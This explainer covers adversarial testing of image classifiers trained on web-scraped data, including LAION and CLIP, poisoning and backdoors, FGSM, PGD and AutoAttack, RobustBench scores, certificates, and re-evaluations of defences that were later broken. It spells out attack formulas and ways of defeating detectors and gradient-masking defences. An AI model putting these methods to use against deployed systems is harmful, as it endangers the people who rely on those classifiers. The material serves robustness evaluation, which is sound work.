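# Adversarial testing of models trained on web-scraped data, and how much it catches

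## Web-scraped data, adversarial examples and what a test can show

Adversarial testing means feeding a machine-learning model inputs that have been altered, chosen or shifted to make it fail, and counting the failures. The models tested are usually classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a set of classes, such as "beagle" or "spam". During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters (often millions or billions of numbers) until its answers fit the training examples. The developers then measure accuracy, the share of right answers, on a held-out test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training.

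For years, people labeled training data by hand. Crowd workers sorted the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification, into 1,000 classes. Many newer models learn from web-scraped data, which software collects from public web pages with little or no checking of individual items. This gives developers more data, but nobody has looked at most of it, and anyone with a website may have contributed to it. Adversarial testing is one way to look for the faults that such data can leave in a model, but it is hard to establish how many of those faults it finds.

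### How a web dataset comes together

Image models learn from pairs of pictures and captions. Web pages hold billions of these pairs because the HTML tag for an image has a field for "alt-text", a description that screen readers can read aloud to visually impaired users. Conceptual Captions, an early collection of such pairs, has about 3 million that remained after several cleaning steps (CC3M). Researchers later relaxed the filters to reach 12 million (CC12M).

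LAION-5B is hundreds of times larger. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues describe in *LAION-5B* (2022) how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive whose recent snapshots each cover around 3 billion web pages. Their software extracted the image tags that had alt-text, guessed the language of each text and downloaded the pictures, using roughly 300 small cloud machines at once. It discarded pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. It then used an existing CLIP model (a kind of model explained below) to score how well each picture matched its text, with a maximum score of 1, and dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This last filter removed most of the pairs, reducing about 50 billion to just under 6 billion.

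People judged the pairs only in spot checks on random samples. The last filter measures only agreement between picture and text, so a pair built to mislead a model will pass if the two seem to match. Schuhmann and colleagues call the dataset unfinished and advise against using it for deployed systems without carefully examining how the resulting models behave.

LAION-5B was released as a list of links to images, each with a caption, the image's size and a few scores. Anyone who wants to train on the data must download the images again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, explain that storage costs, privacy and copyright push maintainers towards this format. The image behind a link can change after the list is released, for instance if the domain expires and a stranger buys it. Other web datasets, such as the regular dumps of Wikipedia,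 are snapshots, so everyone downloads the same stored copy. Both kinds are too large to check by hand. At five seconds per image-caption pair, one person working without a break would need more than 900 years to check LAION-5B.

### How CLIP turns captions into a classifier

A caption may not name what its picture shows, so it can't always serve as a class label. For example, a picture of a beagle may be captioned "Our Rosie enjoying the beach". CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021, avoids this problem by learning which caption belongs to which picture.

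Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. They then trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one that does the same for a text. Each training batch contains 32,768 pairs from the web, but its images and texts could form over a billion pairings. Training adjusts both networks so that the embeddings of the real pairs point in similar directions (a high "cosine similarity") and the embeddings of the wrong pairs do not.

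Turning this into a classifier takes no further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a beagle." and "A photo of a boxer.", and the text network embeds the sentences. The image network embeds the photograph. If sₖ is the similarity between the photograph and the sentence for class k, the model gives that class the probability

p(k) = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

and the most probable class wins. The number τ, called the temperature, comes out of training and controls how sharply the model separates close scores. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a class with similarity 0.30 beats a class with similarity 0.25 by odds of about 148 to 1, so a change to the picture that moves each similarity by a mere 0.05 can swap one confident answer for another.

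The wording of the sentences also affects accuracy, because web captions are seldom single words and a bare "boxer" could mean an athlete. Using the template "A photo of a" instead of the class name alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of its labelled photographs, compared with 11.5% for the earlier attempt cited in the paper. Later models have passed that figure with broadly the same method, which allows one pre-trained model to be used in thousands of different classifiers, along with any fault it learned from the web data.

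### Faults that arise in use and faults that arise in training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, while a person would still classify it correctly. For example, a model might label a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after someone adds a faint layer of noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

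An adversarial test needs a numerical limit on how much the input may change. This limit, called the perturbation budget and usually written as the Greek letter epsilon, is measured by a stated distance. A typical budget for images lets each pixel value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other distances count how many pixels changed, or add up the squared changes over the whole picture, and a model that resists attacks under one distance may fail under another. Limits are harder to set for text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks that words are discrete and the altered sentence has to keep its meaning.

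Testers also have to state how much of the model they can see. In white-box testing, they have the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. A developer attacking the company's own model can work this way. Black-box testers see only outputs, like a spammer who sends out variants of a message and watches which ones arrive. White-box testing gives a view of the worst case, while black-box testing is closer to what most outsiders can do. Black-box attacks can still be effective, since NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image classifier.

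A model can fail without an attacker because of distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained on ordinary web photographs may have to handle satellite images, a task on which Radford and colleagues found CLIP "quite weak". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, distinguishes robustness to such shifts (non-adversarial) from robustness to attacks (adversarial). In both cases, the model stays the same and the input changes.

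Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker places manipulated items in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In one of the first demonstrations that NIST lists, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, and a spam filter trained on it began to block genuine messages.

A backdoor is a learned response to a specific pattern, called the trigger; without the trigger, the model behaves normally. In the first published backdoor attack, BadNets (2017), researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker has to plant the pattern in the training data and later present the trigger to the finished model. Planting the pattern is the hard part when the data is curated, but publishing a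 page may be enough to do it when the data is scraped from the web.

### Why an ordinary test set misses these faults

A held-out test set is a sample of typical inputs, so it gives a good estimate of how often the model fails on inputs like those. The faults above occur on inputs that are rare, or that somebody picked because the model fails on them.

Adversarial examples in deep networks seemed paradoxical when researchers first described them, because a network that generalises well should not fail on pictures that look identical to ones it gets right. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet they lie close to virtually every test case. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a toy classifier that sorts numbers into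 positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier scores 100% on any random test set, even though there are rational numbers, which it gets wrong, arbitrarily close to every number in the set.

Real networks may not look like this, and the 2016 paper itself raises the question of what mechanism could create such pockets of error. Goodfellow and colleagues argue for a simpler cause, which is that networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. A simple example shows why that would be enough. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a linear model gives each number a weight of the same size. If every number moves by epsilon in the direction that increases the error, all 150,528 small effects add up. If every number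 moves by epsilon in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only about 388 times a single effect (the square root of 150,528). The chosen change is therefore about 388 times as strong as random noise of the same size, so a test set with many grainy photographs would not reveal the weakness.

Tests can also miss some kinds of poisoning. NIST notes that poisoning which degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in ordinary metrics such as accuracy. Targeted and backdoor poisoning affect only a few inputs, and a clean test set contains no triggers. Testing on a held-out part of the scraped data can even raise a backdoored model's score. If one image-caption pair in 10,000 has a trigger and a false caption, a held-out set of 10,000 pairs will contain about one of them. The model gains a point for its backdoor on that pair because the false caption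 counts as the right answer.

Adversarial testing searches for failures instead of sampling typical inputs, and two measures summarise the result. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack gets the result it wants. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly and an attack flips 600 of those, robust accuracy is 20%. The attack success rate is 75% of the photographs the model originally got right, or 60% of all the photographs, so a success rate means very little without its denominator. Both measures also depend on the attack. A better one might flip 700 photographs, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure.

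Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

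### Measuring what a test catches

A successful attack reveals a real fault, which anyone with the model can confirm by rerunning the input, but a failed attack may mean that there is no fault or that the attack was too weak. This makes it hard to measure a test's catch rate, the share of faults known to exist that it finds. Finding 30 backdoors would be an excellent result if there were 32 and a poor one if there were 3,000, so the catch rate can't be calculated without a known total.

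A single photograph may have an enormous number of adversarial versions within the budget that make the model fail, so testers count the photographs that have at least one. For some photographs, a mathematical proof can show that none exists. NIST describes certified methods, which guarantee that no change within a given budget will alter the model's answer, though they cover only part of a test set and some do not scale to large models. Combined with an attack's results, such proofs give a minimum catch rate. Suppose an attack breaks the model on 40% of photographs and a proof shows that another 40% are safe. The remaining 20% are unknown, so the attack has found at least two thirds of the vulnerable photographs and perhaps all of them. Usually no such proof is available, and researchers use three other approaches.

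Testers can plant faults themselves so that they know exactly how many there are to find. For example, a team might train 100 models, put backdoors into 50 and count how many of those its detection tool catches. The team also runs the tool on the 50 clean models to measure false alarms, since a tool that flags every model would have a perfect catch rate. The result holds only for faults that resemble the planted ones, and people plant faults they can already imagine. NIST observes that most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. Some of them failed on malware classifiers when attackers poisoned the training files without changing their labels.

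Another approach is to wait for somebody else to find what the test missed. Researchers publish a defence along with tests that it passes, and later another group breaks it, often with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. According to NIST, stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned defences that were evaluated under weak ones. These misses are real, not made up to check the test. But the record includes only defences that somebody tried to attack, and a flawed defence that nobody re-examined looks the same as one that works. The total number of known flaws also keeps growing as new attacks arrive, so a catch rate calculated this way can only fall, and nobody can say when it has stopped falling.

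The remaining option is to compare test results with failures in the field. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Evidence like this shows whether a laboratory test targets the right faults, which neither planted faults nor later laboratory attacks can do. It is poor evidence for a rate, though, because field data contain only the failures that someone noticed. The 4,600 pages, for example, would not include any phishing page that the detector had classified as safe with high confidence.

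## The standard attack suite for image classifiers

Researchers who publish a robust image classifier usually report its score against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Each attack starts from a photograph that the model classifies correctly and searches, within the perturbation budget, for an altered version that the model misclassifies. The search finds failures that random changes would almost never produce.

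### Why a search beats random changes

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of its 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and answers "beagle" if the total is above zero. A photograph scores 1.5, and a tester may raise or lower each input by up to 0.02. If the tester knows the weights, they can lower every input with a positive weight by 0.02 and raise every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so all 1,000 together lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the classifier no longer answers "beagle".

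A tester who picks the directions at random gets about half of them right, so the effects nearly cancel and the typical shift is 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.06. Flipping the answer requires at least 875 of the 1,000 moves to go the right way, and the odds of that happening by chance are below 1 in 10¹²⁰. Random testing will therefore almost certainly miss the failure, even though a change of exactly the same size breaks the model when the directions are chosen correctly.

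Attackers use the gradient of a neural network's loss because the network has no single list of weights to read off. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps them fixed and adjusts the image to increase it.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the change that the method adds to the image as ε · sign(∇ₓJ), so the altered image is

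x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and throws away its size. On the linear classifier above, this formula gives exactly the informed tester's move, and nothing else within the budget does better. It also works well on neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues report that one of theirs misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

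Neural networks are not linear, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) follows the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version and finds that this path crosses many regions, and the network behaves like a different linear function in each. Attack directions cross more of these regions than random directions do, which contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why their method works. The method still works, but the gradient at the original image stops matching the gradient further along the path.

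Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, writes the step as

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and "clip" pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. If a pixel value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it has to stay between 92 and 108, so a step to 109 ends at 108. Dong sets α to 0.15 times the budget and takes 20 steps in white-box tests. That is enough to travel three times the budget, so the search can reach the edge, change direction and try elsewhere. Many testers also start from a random point within the budget and repeat the search several times, because a single run can get stuck.

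### AutoAttack's four attacks

PGD is popular and takes little compute, but running it badly makes a model look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute this partly to the fixed step size in the usual version. With most settings, the loss stops rising after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of a test's strength, and a test with 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one with 50.

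The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish. Suppose a model chooses between two classes and scores the right one 5 higher, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. Multiplying all of the model's scores by 100 doesn't change its answer to any picture, but it raises the lead to 500. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in the number format that most networks use. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero and PGD was ineffective, but dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement of the model's robustness.

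AutoAttack contains two improved versions of PGD. The first, APGD-CE, keeps the cross-entropy loss but adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget, to explore the whole permitted range, and checks progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

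APGD-DLR moves in the same way but uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The basic version takes the right class's score minus the highest wrong score and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the right class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the ratio is 3/6 = 0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The ratio falls below zero when a wrong class has the highest score, so the attack tries to lower it to that point. AutoAttack runs the attack against nine wrong classes.

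FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, again for nine wrong classes, and the test checks whether that change fits the budget. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can break a model whose gradients are zero or misleading. It changes square patches of the image at random, keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake, and uses up to 5,000 queries. A photograph counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it, so no attack can raise the score.

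The choice of loss made more difference than the choice of step. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% with automatic steps, and 48.53% with both automatic steps and the new loss. A well-run PGD attack can still be effective, though. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for PGD and AutoAttack on four robust ImageNet models, using the same 1,000 photographs. PGD with 100 steps broke between 85% and 91% as many photographs as AutoAttack.

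Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed robust models. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and a version that needed slightly more computation did so in all but one. The drop was more than 10% for 13 models, and several defences were broken, so the original tests had missed real faults. Some of the papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of these failures. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

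### The RobustBench leaders

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. The leaderboard accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard also lists a "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if somebody has found a better attack.

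The CIFAR-10 test lets the attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. An undefended model classifies 94.78% of the photographs correctly before the attacks and 0.0% after them. The RobustBench leader, a model from 2024, scores 93.68% before and 73.71% after. Like most models on the list, it relies on adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated during training. The best-known early model of this kind, from 2018, scored 44.04% after the attacks. Much larger networks and extra training images account for part of the progress since then, and the leader used 300 million additional synthetic images.

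On ImageNet the budget is smaller, at 4 steps out of 255. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the top model scores 62.12% under AutoAttack and 78.80% on unaltered photographs. The model dates from 2024 and uses MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a network that has already been adversarially trained. In July 2026, Bunzel found no models newer than 2024 on RobustBench, so both records had stood for about two years.

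The ImageNet record might fall by a few points under an attack tailored to MeanSparse, as scores did on CIFAR-10. Adding MeanSparse to the leading kind of network there appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%, but a tailored attack reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the leader's score without MeanSparse. Another CIFAR-10 model with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unmodified images. The top-ranked robust ImageNet model is 12.2 percentage points behind the best undefended model, which gets 91.0% right. Some of this gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with undefended versions of the same designs, the average loss was 8.5 points. Of those 30 models, 29 used no training data beyond ImageNet, so the ranking provides little direct evidence about models trained on web-scraped data, such as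 CLIP. Other researchers have attacked CLIP with similar gradient methods.

### Comparing the models with people

A robust accuracy of 100% is a sensible goal only if a person would still give every altered picture its original label. This is part of the definition of an adversarial example, but AutoAttack can't check it and applies the original label to any picture within the budget. If some changes of 8 steps turn a blurry little cat into a blurry little dog, a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong.

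Models seem to be well behind people, the usual benchmark for robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper behind the CIFAR-10 leader for the argument that more computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap to human-level robustness under current training methods. The size of that gap depends on how often people misclassify images altered within the perturbation budget.

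Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures on which two of the four robust ImageNet models mentioned above confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each of the 1,008 pictures. Each model's labels matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

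Some of this follows from the design. Two models gave opposite answers to every picture, so each person had to agree with exactly one of them, and average agreement for the four models would be about 50% however good the models were. A better comparison is with 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures.

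Reznik and colleagues built these pictures from scratch instead of altering photographs within a budget, so their study does not measure how often a budget of 8 steps, or 4, would fool a person. It does show that a model can give stable answers around ordinary photographs, which is all that robust accuracy measures, and still classify other pictures differently from people.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

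An attack tries only a few hundred or a few thousand of the altered versions that the budget allows. If the model classifies all of those correctly, the photograph counts toward robust accuracy even if the model would misclassify an untried version, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one.

The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 gives some idea of how loose the bound is. Of its 98 defended models, 16 have a best known score below their AutoAttack score. In 12 of those 16 the difference is less than 0.4 points, which suggests that AutoAttack usually gets close to the strongest attack anyone has tried. In the other four it is between 2 and 11 points. One defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also tried adversarial images made for the model it was based on. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers ran more repetitions of attacks that AutoAttack already includes.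 Nobody has reported a lower score for the remaining 82 models, but it is hard to tell how many people have tried. Tailored attacks have been breaking defences for longer than this list shows.

Habibi and colleagues recently tested their own CIFAR-10 model, which is not on the RobustBench leaderboard and was built without adversarial training. Because the model starts each classification from random internal states, they used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages the gradient over 20 runs. They measured a robust accuracy of 76.63%, which is higher than the RobustBench leader's, but they do not claim that the two tests are equivalent.

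Habibi and colleagues then tried a much simpler transfer attack, in which they used PGD to make adversarial pictures for a standard network and showed the same pictures to the new model. Robust accuracy dropped to 70.59%, so an attack that used no information about the model had found more failures than one with full access to it. Earlier checks had looked reassuring. Robust accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps, and Square Attack, which has less access to the model, did worse than the white-box attacks, as it should when gradients are informative. The 70.59% figure is an upper bound. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may reduce it, and counting a photograph as broken if either attack succeeded could also give a lower number.

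### Robustness as a curve

A score at one budget also doesn't show how the model behaves at other budgets. If two models both score 60% at 8 steps, one might still get 50% right at 12 steps while the other gets nothing right. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the single number with a curve. The method searches for the smallest change to each photograph that makes the model fail. The curve ρ(ε) is the share of photographs for which this change is larger than the budget ε. It equals ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero and falls as the budget grows.

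An attack can overestimate the smallest change that causes a failure, because finding a failure at distance 5 does not rule out one at distance 3. It cannot underestimate that change, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. Since the true curve is unknown, Scionis and colleagues compare each attack with the best result of a pool of attacks, a method they took from an earlier benchmark, AttackBench.

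Suppose attack A breaks three photographs with changes of size 2, 5 and 9, and attack B breaks them with changes of 3, 4 and 6. The smallest changes in the pool for each photograph are then 2, 4 and 6. AttackBench's "optimality" score compares the areas under the curves, up to the budget at which the pool has broken everything (6 here). An attack that matches the pool scores 100%. A and B each score 83% alone but 100% together, because A finds the smaller change for the first photograph and B finds it for the other two. This is why it helps to combine attacks, and why Scionis and colleagues let an algorithm decide how much computing each attack gets instead of dividing it equally.

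They used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 photographs for each. The algorithm chose its combinations using 17 of the models, and they then tested the combinations on the other 13. They measured computation in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the model. The table compares the largest combination, with 12,000 queries, to AutoAttack. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

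| How the test measures a change | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at AutoAttack's usual budget | Average robust accuracy at that budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (ℓ₁) | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ₂) | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

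AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the usual budget when distance is measured by the largest single change, as in the RobustBench scores quoted above. On that measure, it achieved more than 98% of the pool's best result on every held-out model. It did worst on straight-line distance on ImageNet, where it achieved between 94% and 97%. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3% and the new combination left 15.5%, so almost a quarter of the photographs that had seemed safe under AutoAttack were vulnerable.

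The comparison somewhat favours the new combinations, because they consist of attacks from the pool that defines a perfect score. They also had 12,000 queries, while AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 on any held-out model. On straight-line distance, though, a combination with 4,000 queries did as well as AutoAttack or better on 12 of the 13 curves. The pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so its results can be misleading for a defence that hides gradients, which Scionis and colleagues list as a limitation. A score of 99% therefore means that an attack is close to the best in this pool, and the whole pool may have missed some of a model's weaknesses.

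Model rankings depended on the perturbation budget. When the team ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack at ten budgets, measured by straight-line (L2) distance, 17 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, with budgets measured by the largest change to any one pixel value (L∞), all 10 models moved by at least two. Under the L∞ measure, however, the team saw only one pair of models swap places at a budget above the usual one, so most of the reshuffling probably happens at smaller budgets, where ordinary accuracy counts for more.

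How changes were measured made an even larger difference. One CIFAR-10 model ranked first by largest single change, the measure used in its adversarial training. The same model ranked 13th by number of changed pixels, 14th by sum of changes and 16th by straight-line distance. A buyer who picks the top model by largest single change may get a mediocre one if attackers make large changes to a few pixels.

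A tester can also use the curves to reject a weak defence early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an older model's curve after 12,000, the tester can stop, because extra queries never raise a measured curve. The tester can't accept a defence early in the same way, since a curve that looks good after 12,000 queries might still drop after 100,000.

### Certificates as a lower bound

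A certificate is a proof that no change to a photograph within a given budget will alter the model's answer. The share of test photographs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy at that budget.

Both bounds are available for one model on the RobustBench list, a small five-layer network for CIFAR-10. It classifies 44.73% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack it still classifies 32.64% correctly, and a proof guarantees at least 32.24% under any allowed alteration. The attack therefore broke 12.09% of the photographs, and at most 12.49% were breakable, so it caught at least 96.8% of the vulnerable ones. Making the proof possible required a model that misclassifies more than half of the unaltered photographs. Proofs of this type track the range of values that every layer of the network could produce,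 and they take more computation and give looser estimates as the network grows.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The developer adds random noise to a photograph many times, has the network classify every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the photograph cannot overturn the vote, because the noisy copies of the old and new photographs are so similar. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of the guaranteed safe distance as

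r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, E₀ is a cautiously low estimate of the top answer's share of the votes, E₁ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve. With σ = 0.5, E₀ = 0.9 and E₁ = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so r is 0.64. This is a straight-line distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, it allows each value to move by about 0.4 on the 0 to 255 scale, a tenth of the usual ImageNet budget. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, and it holds with high probability, not certainty, because the votes are a sample.

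Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate does not make a model secure. It guarantees that nearby inputs will get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered a photograph, the model can certify the false answer, and the certificate then measures the distance back to the true one. They give the example of a useless classifier that certifies every input because it always returns the same class with 75% of the vote. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and that guarantees about pixel changes are unlikely to cover other alterations, such as rotating the picture. Their main worry is that developers who see the word "guaranteed" will drop other precautions.

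This is a strong objection to relying on certificates in use, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, but it has much less force in testing, where every photograph has a label. The classifier that always gives the same answer would have a certified accuracy of only 10% on ten equally common classes, so it would be obviously bad. Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual interpretation works in academic tests that presume the true class, and that the answer will not change if an attacker really does stay within the certified distance.

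If a model was trained on web-scraped data, an attacker may not need to cross that distance. Someone who has planted a backdoor can present a photograph containing the trigger, and the model might then certify the attacker's chosen class.

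## Defences that passed their authors' own tests

Four re-evaluations between 2017 and 2022 covered 38 different defences that had passed their authors' own tests. Of these, 36 did clearly worse than their authors had reported, and the other two used adversarial training.

### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways of making a network classify adversarial examples correctly, and most had failed. Some turned to detecting and rejecting the altered images, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested the ten detectors from the first seven papers on this approach. They rebuilt the code for seven of the ten because the original authors had not released it, even on request.

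The original tests mostly used weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The re-test began with a stronger attack that takes many steps and looks for the smallest change that fools the model. This attack was not designed to evade the detector, which should be the easiest case for the defender, yet six of the ten schemes did much worse than their authors believed. One of them, a second network that takes the first network's inner layers as input, had caught 99% of the images made by simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the images made by the stronger attack, and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

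They then wrote attacks that assumed the attacker knew the detector and its parameters. For several schemes, they treated "adversarial" as an extra class, so an altered image had to be classified as the attacker's chosen class rather than as adversarial. All ten schemes failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets such as MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

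One detection scheme had passed its original test because of a quirk in MNIST. It looked for unusual values in the components of an image that normally vary least, and these values differed between altered and ordinary digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels around the edge are nearly always exactly zero, and the attack had raised them slightly above zero. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs.

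The detector that held up best switches off random parts of the network, classifies the image about 30 times and rejects it if the answers vary too much. It caught 60% of the adversarial images from the first attack tailored to it. Carlini and Wagner found that they had combined the network and detector into a function that was poorly suited to optimization. They replaced the function and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time, so stopping after the first one would have overstated the detector's catch rate. On CIFAR-10, the new attack had to change images about five times as much as it would for an undefended network, though people still could not see the changes.

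### Gradients that mislead the attack

Within a year, iterative attacks such as PGD had become the usual test, and a new group of defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that argued for white-box robustness (robustness to attackers who know the defence) without a mathematical proof. One of the nine teams had tested its defence with only a single gradient step. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that mislead attacks. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, but could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two.

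An iterative attack makes progress only if the gradient points towards higher loss. A defence can make the gradient misleading and still leave many adversarial examples within the allowed perturbation size, so the attack fails and the model looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has three main causes.

A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step that jumps instead of changing smoothly. Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, and compression rounds numbers off. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is useless. But the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original. A tester can therefore run the real clean-up when computing the model's answer and pretend, when computing the gradient, that the clean-up did nothing. If g is the clean-up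 step and f the classifier, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Athalye and colleagues called the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Each direction it gives is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. One paper had reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for its best clean-up methods, and the new attack reduced that to 0%.

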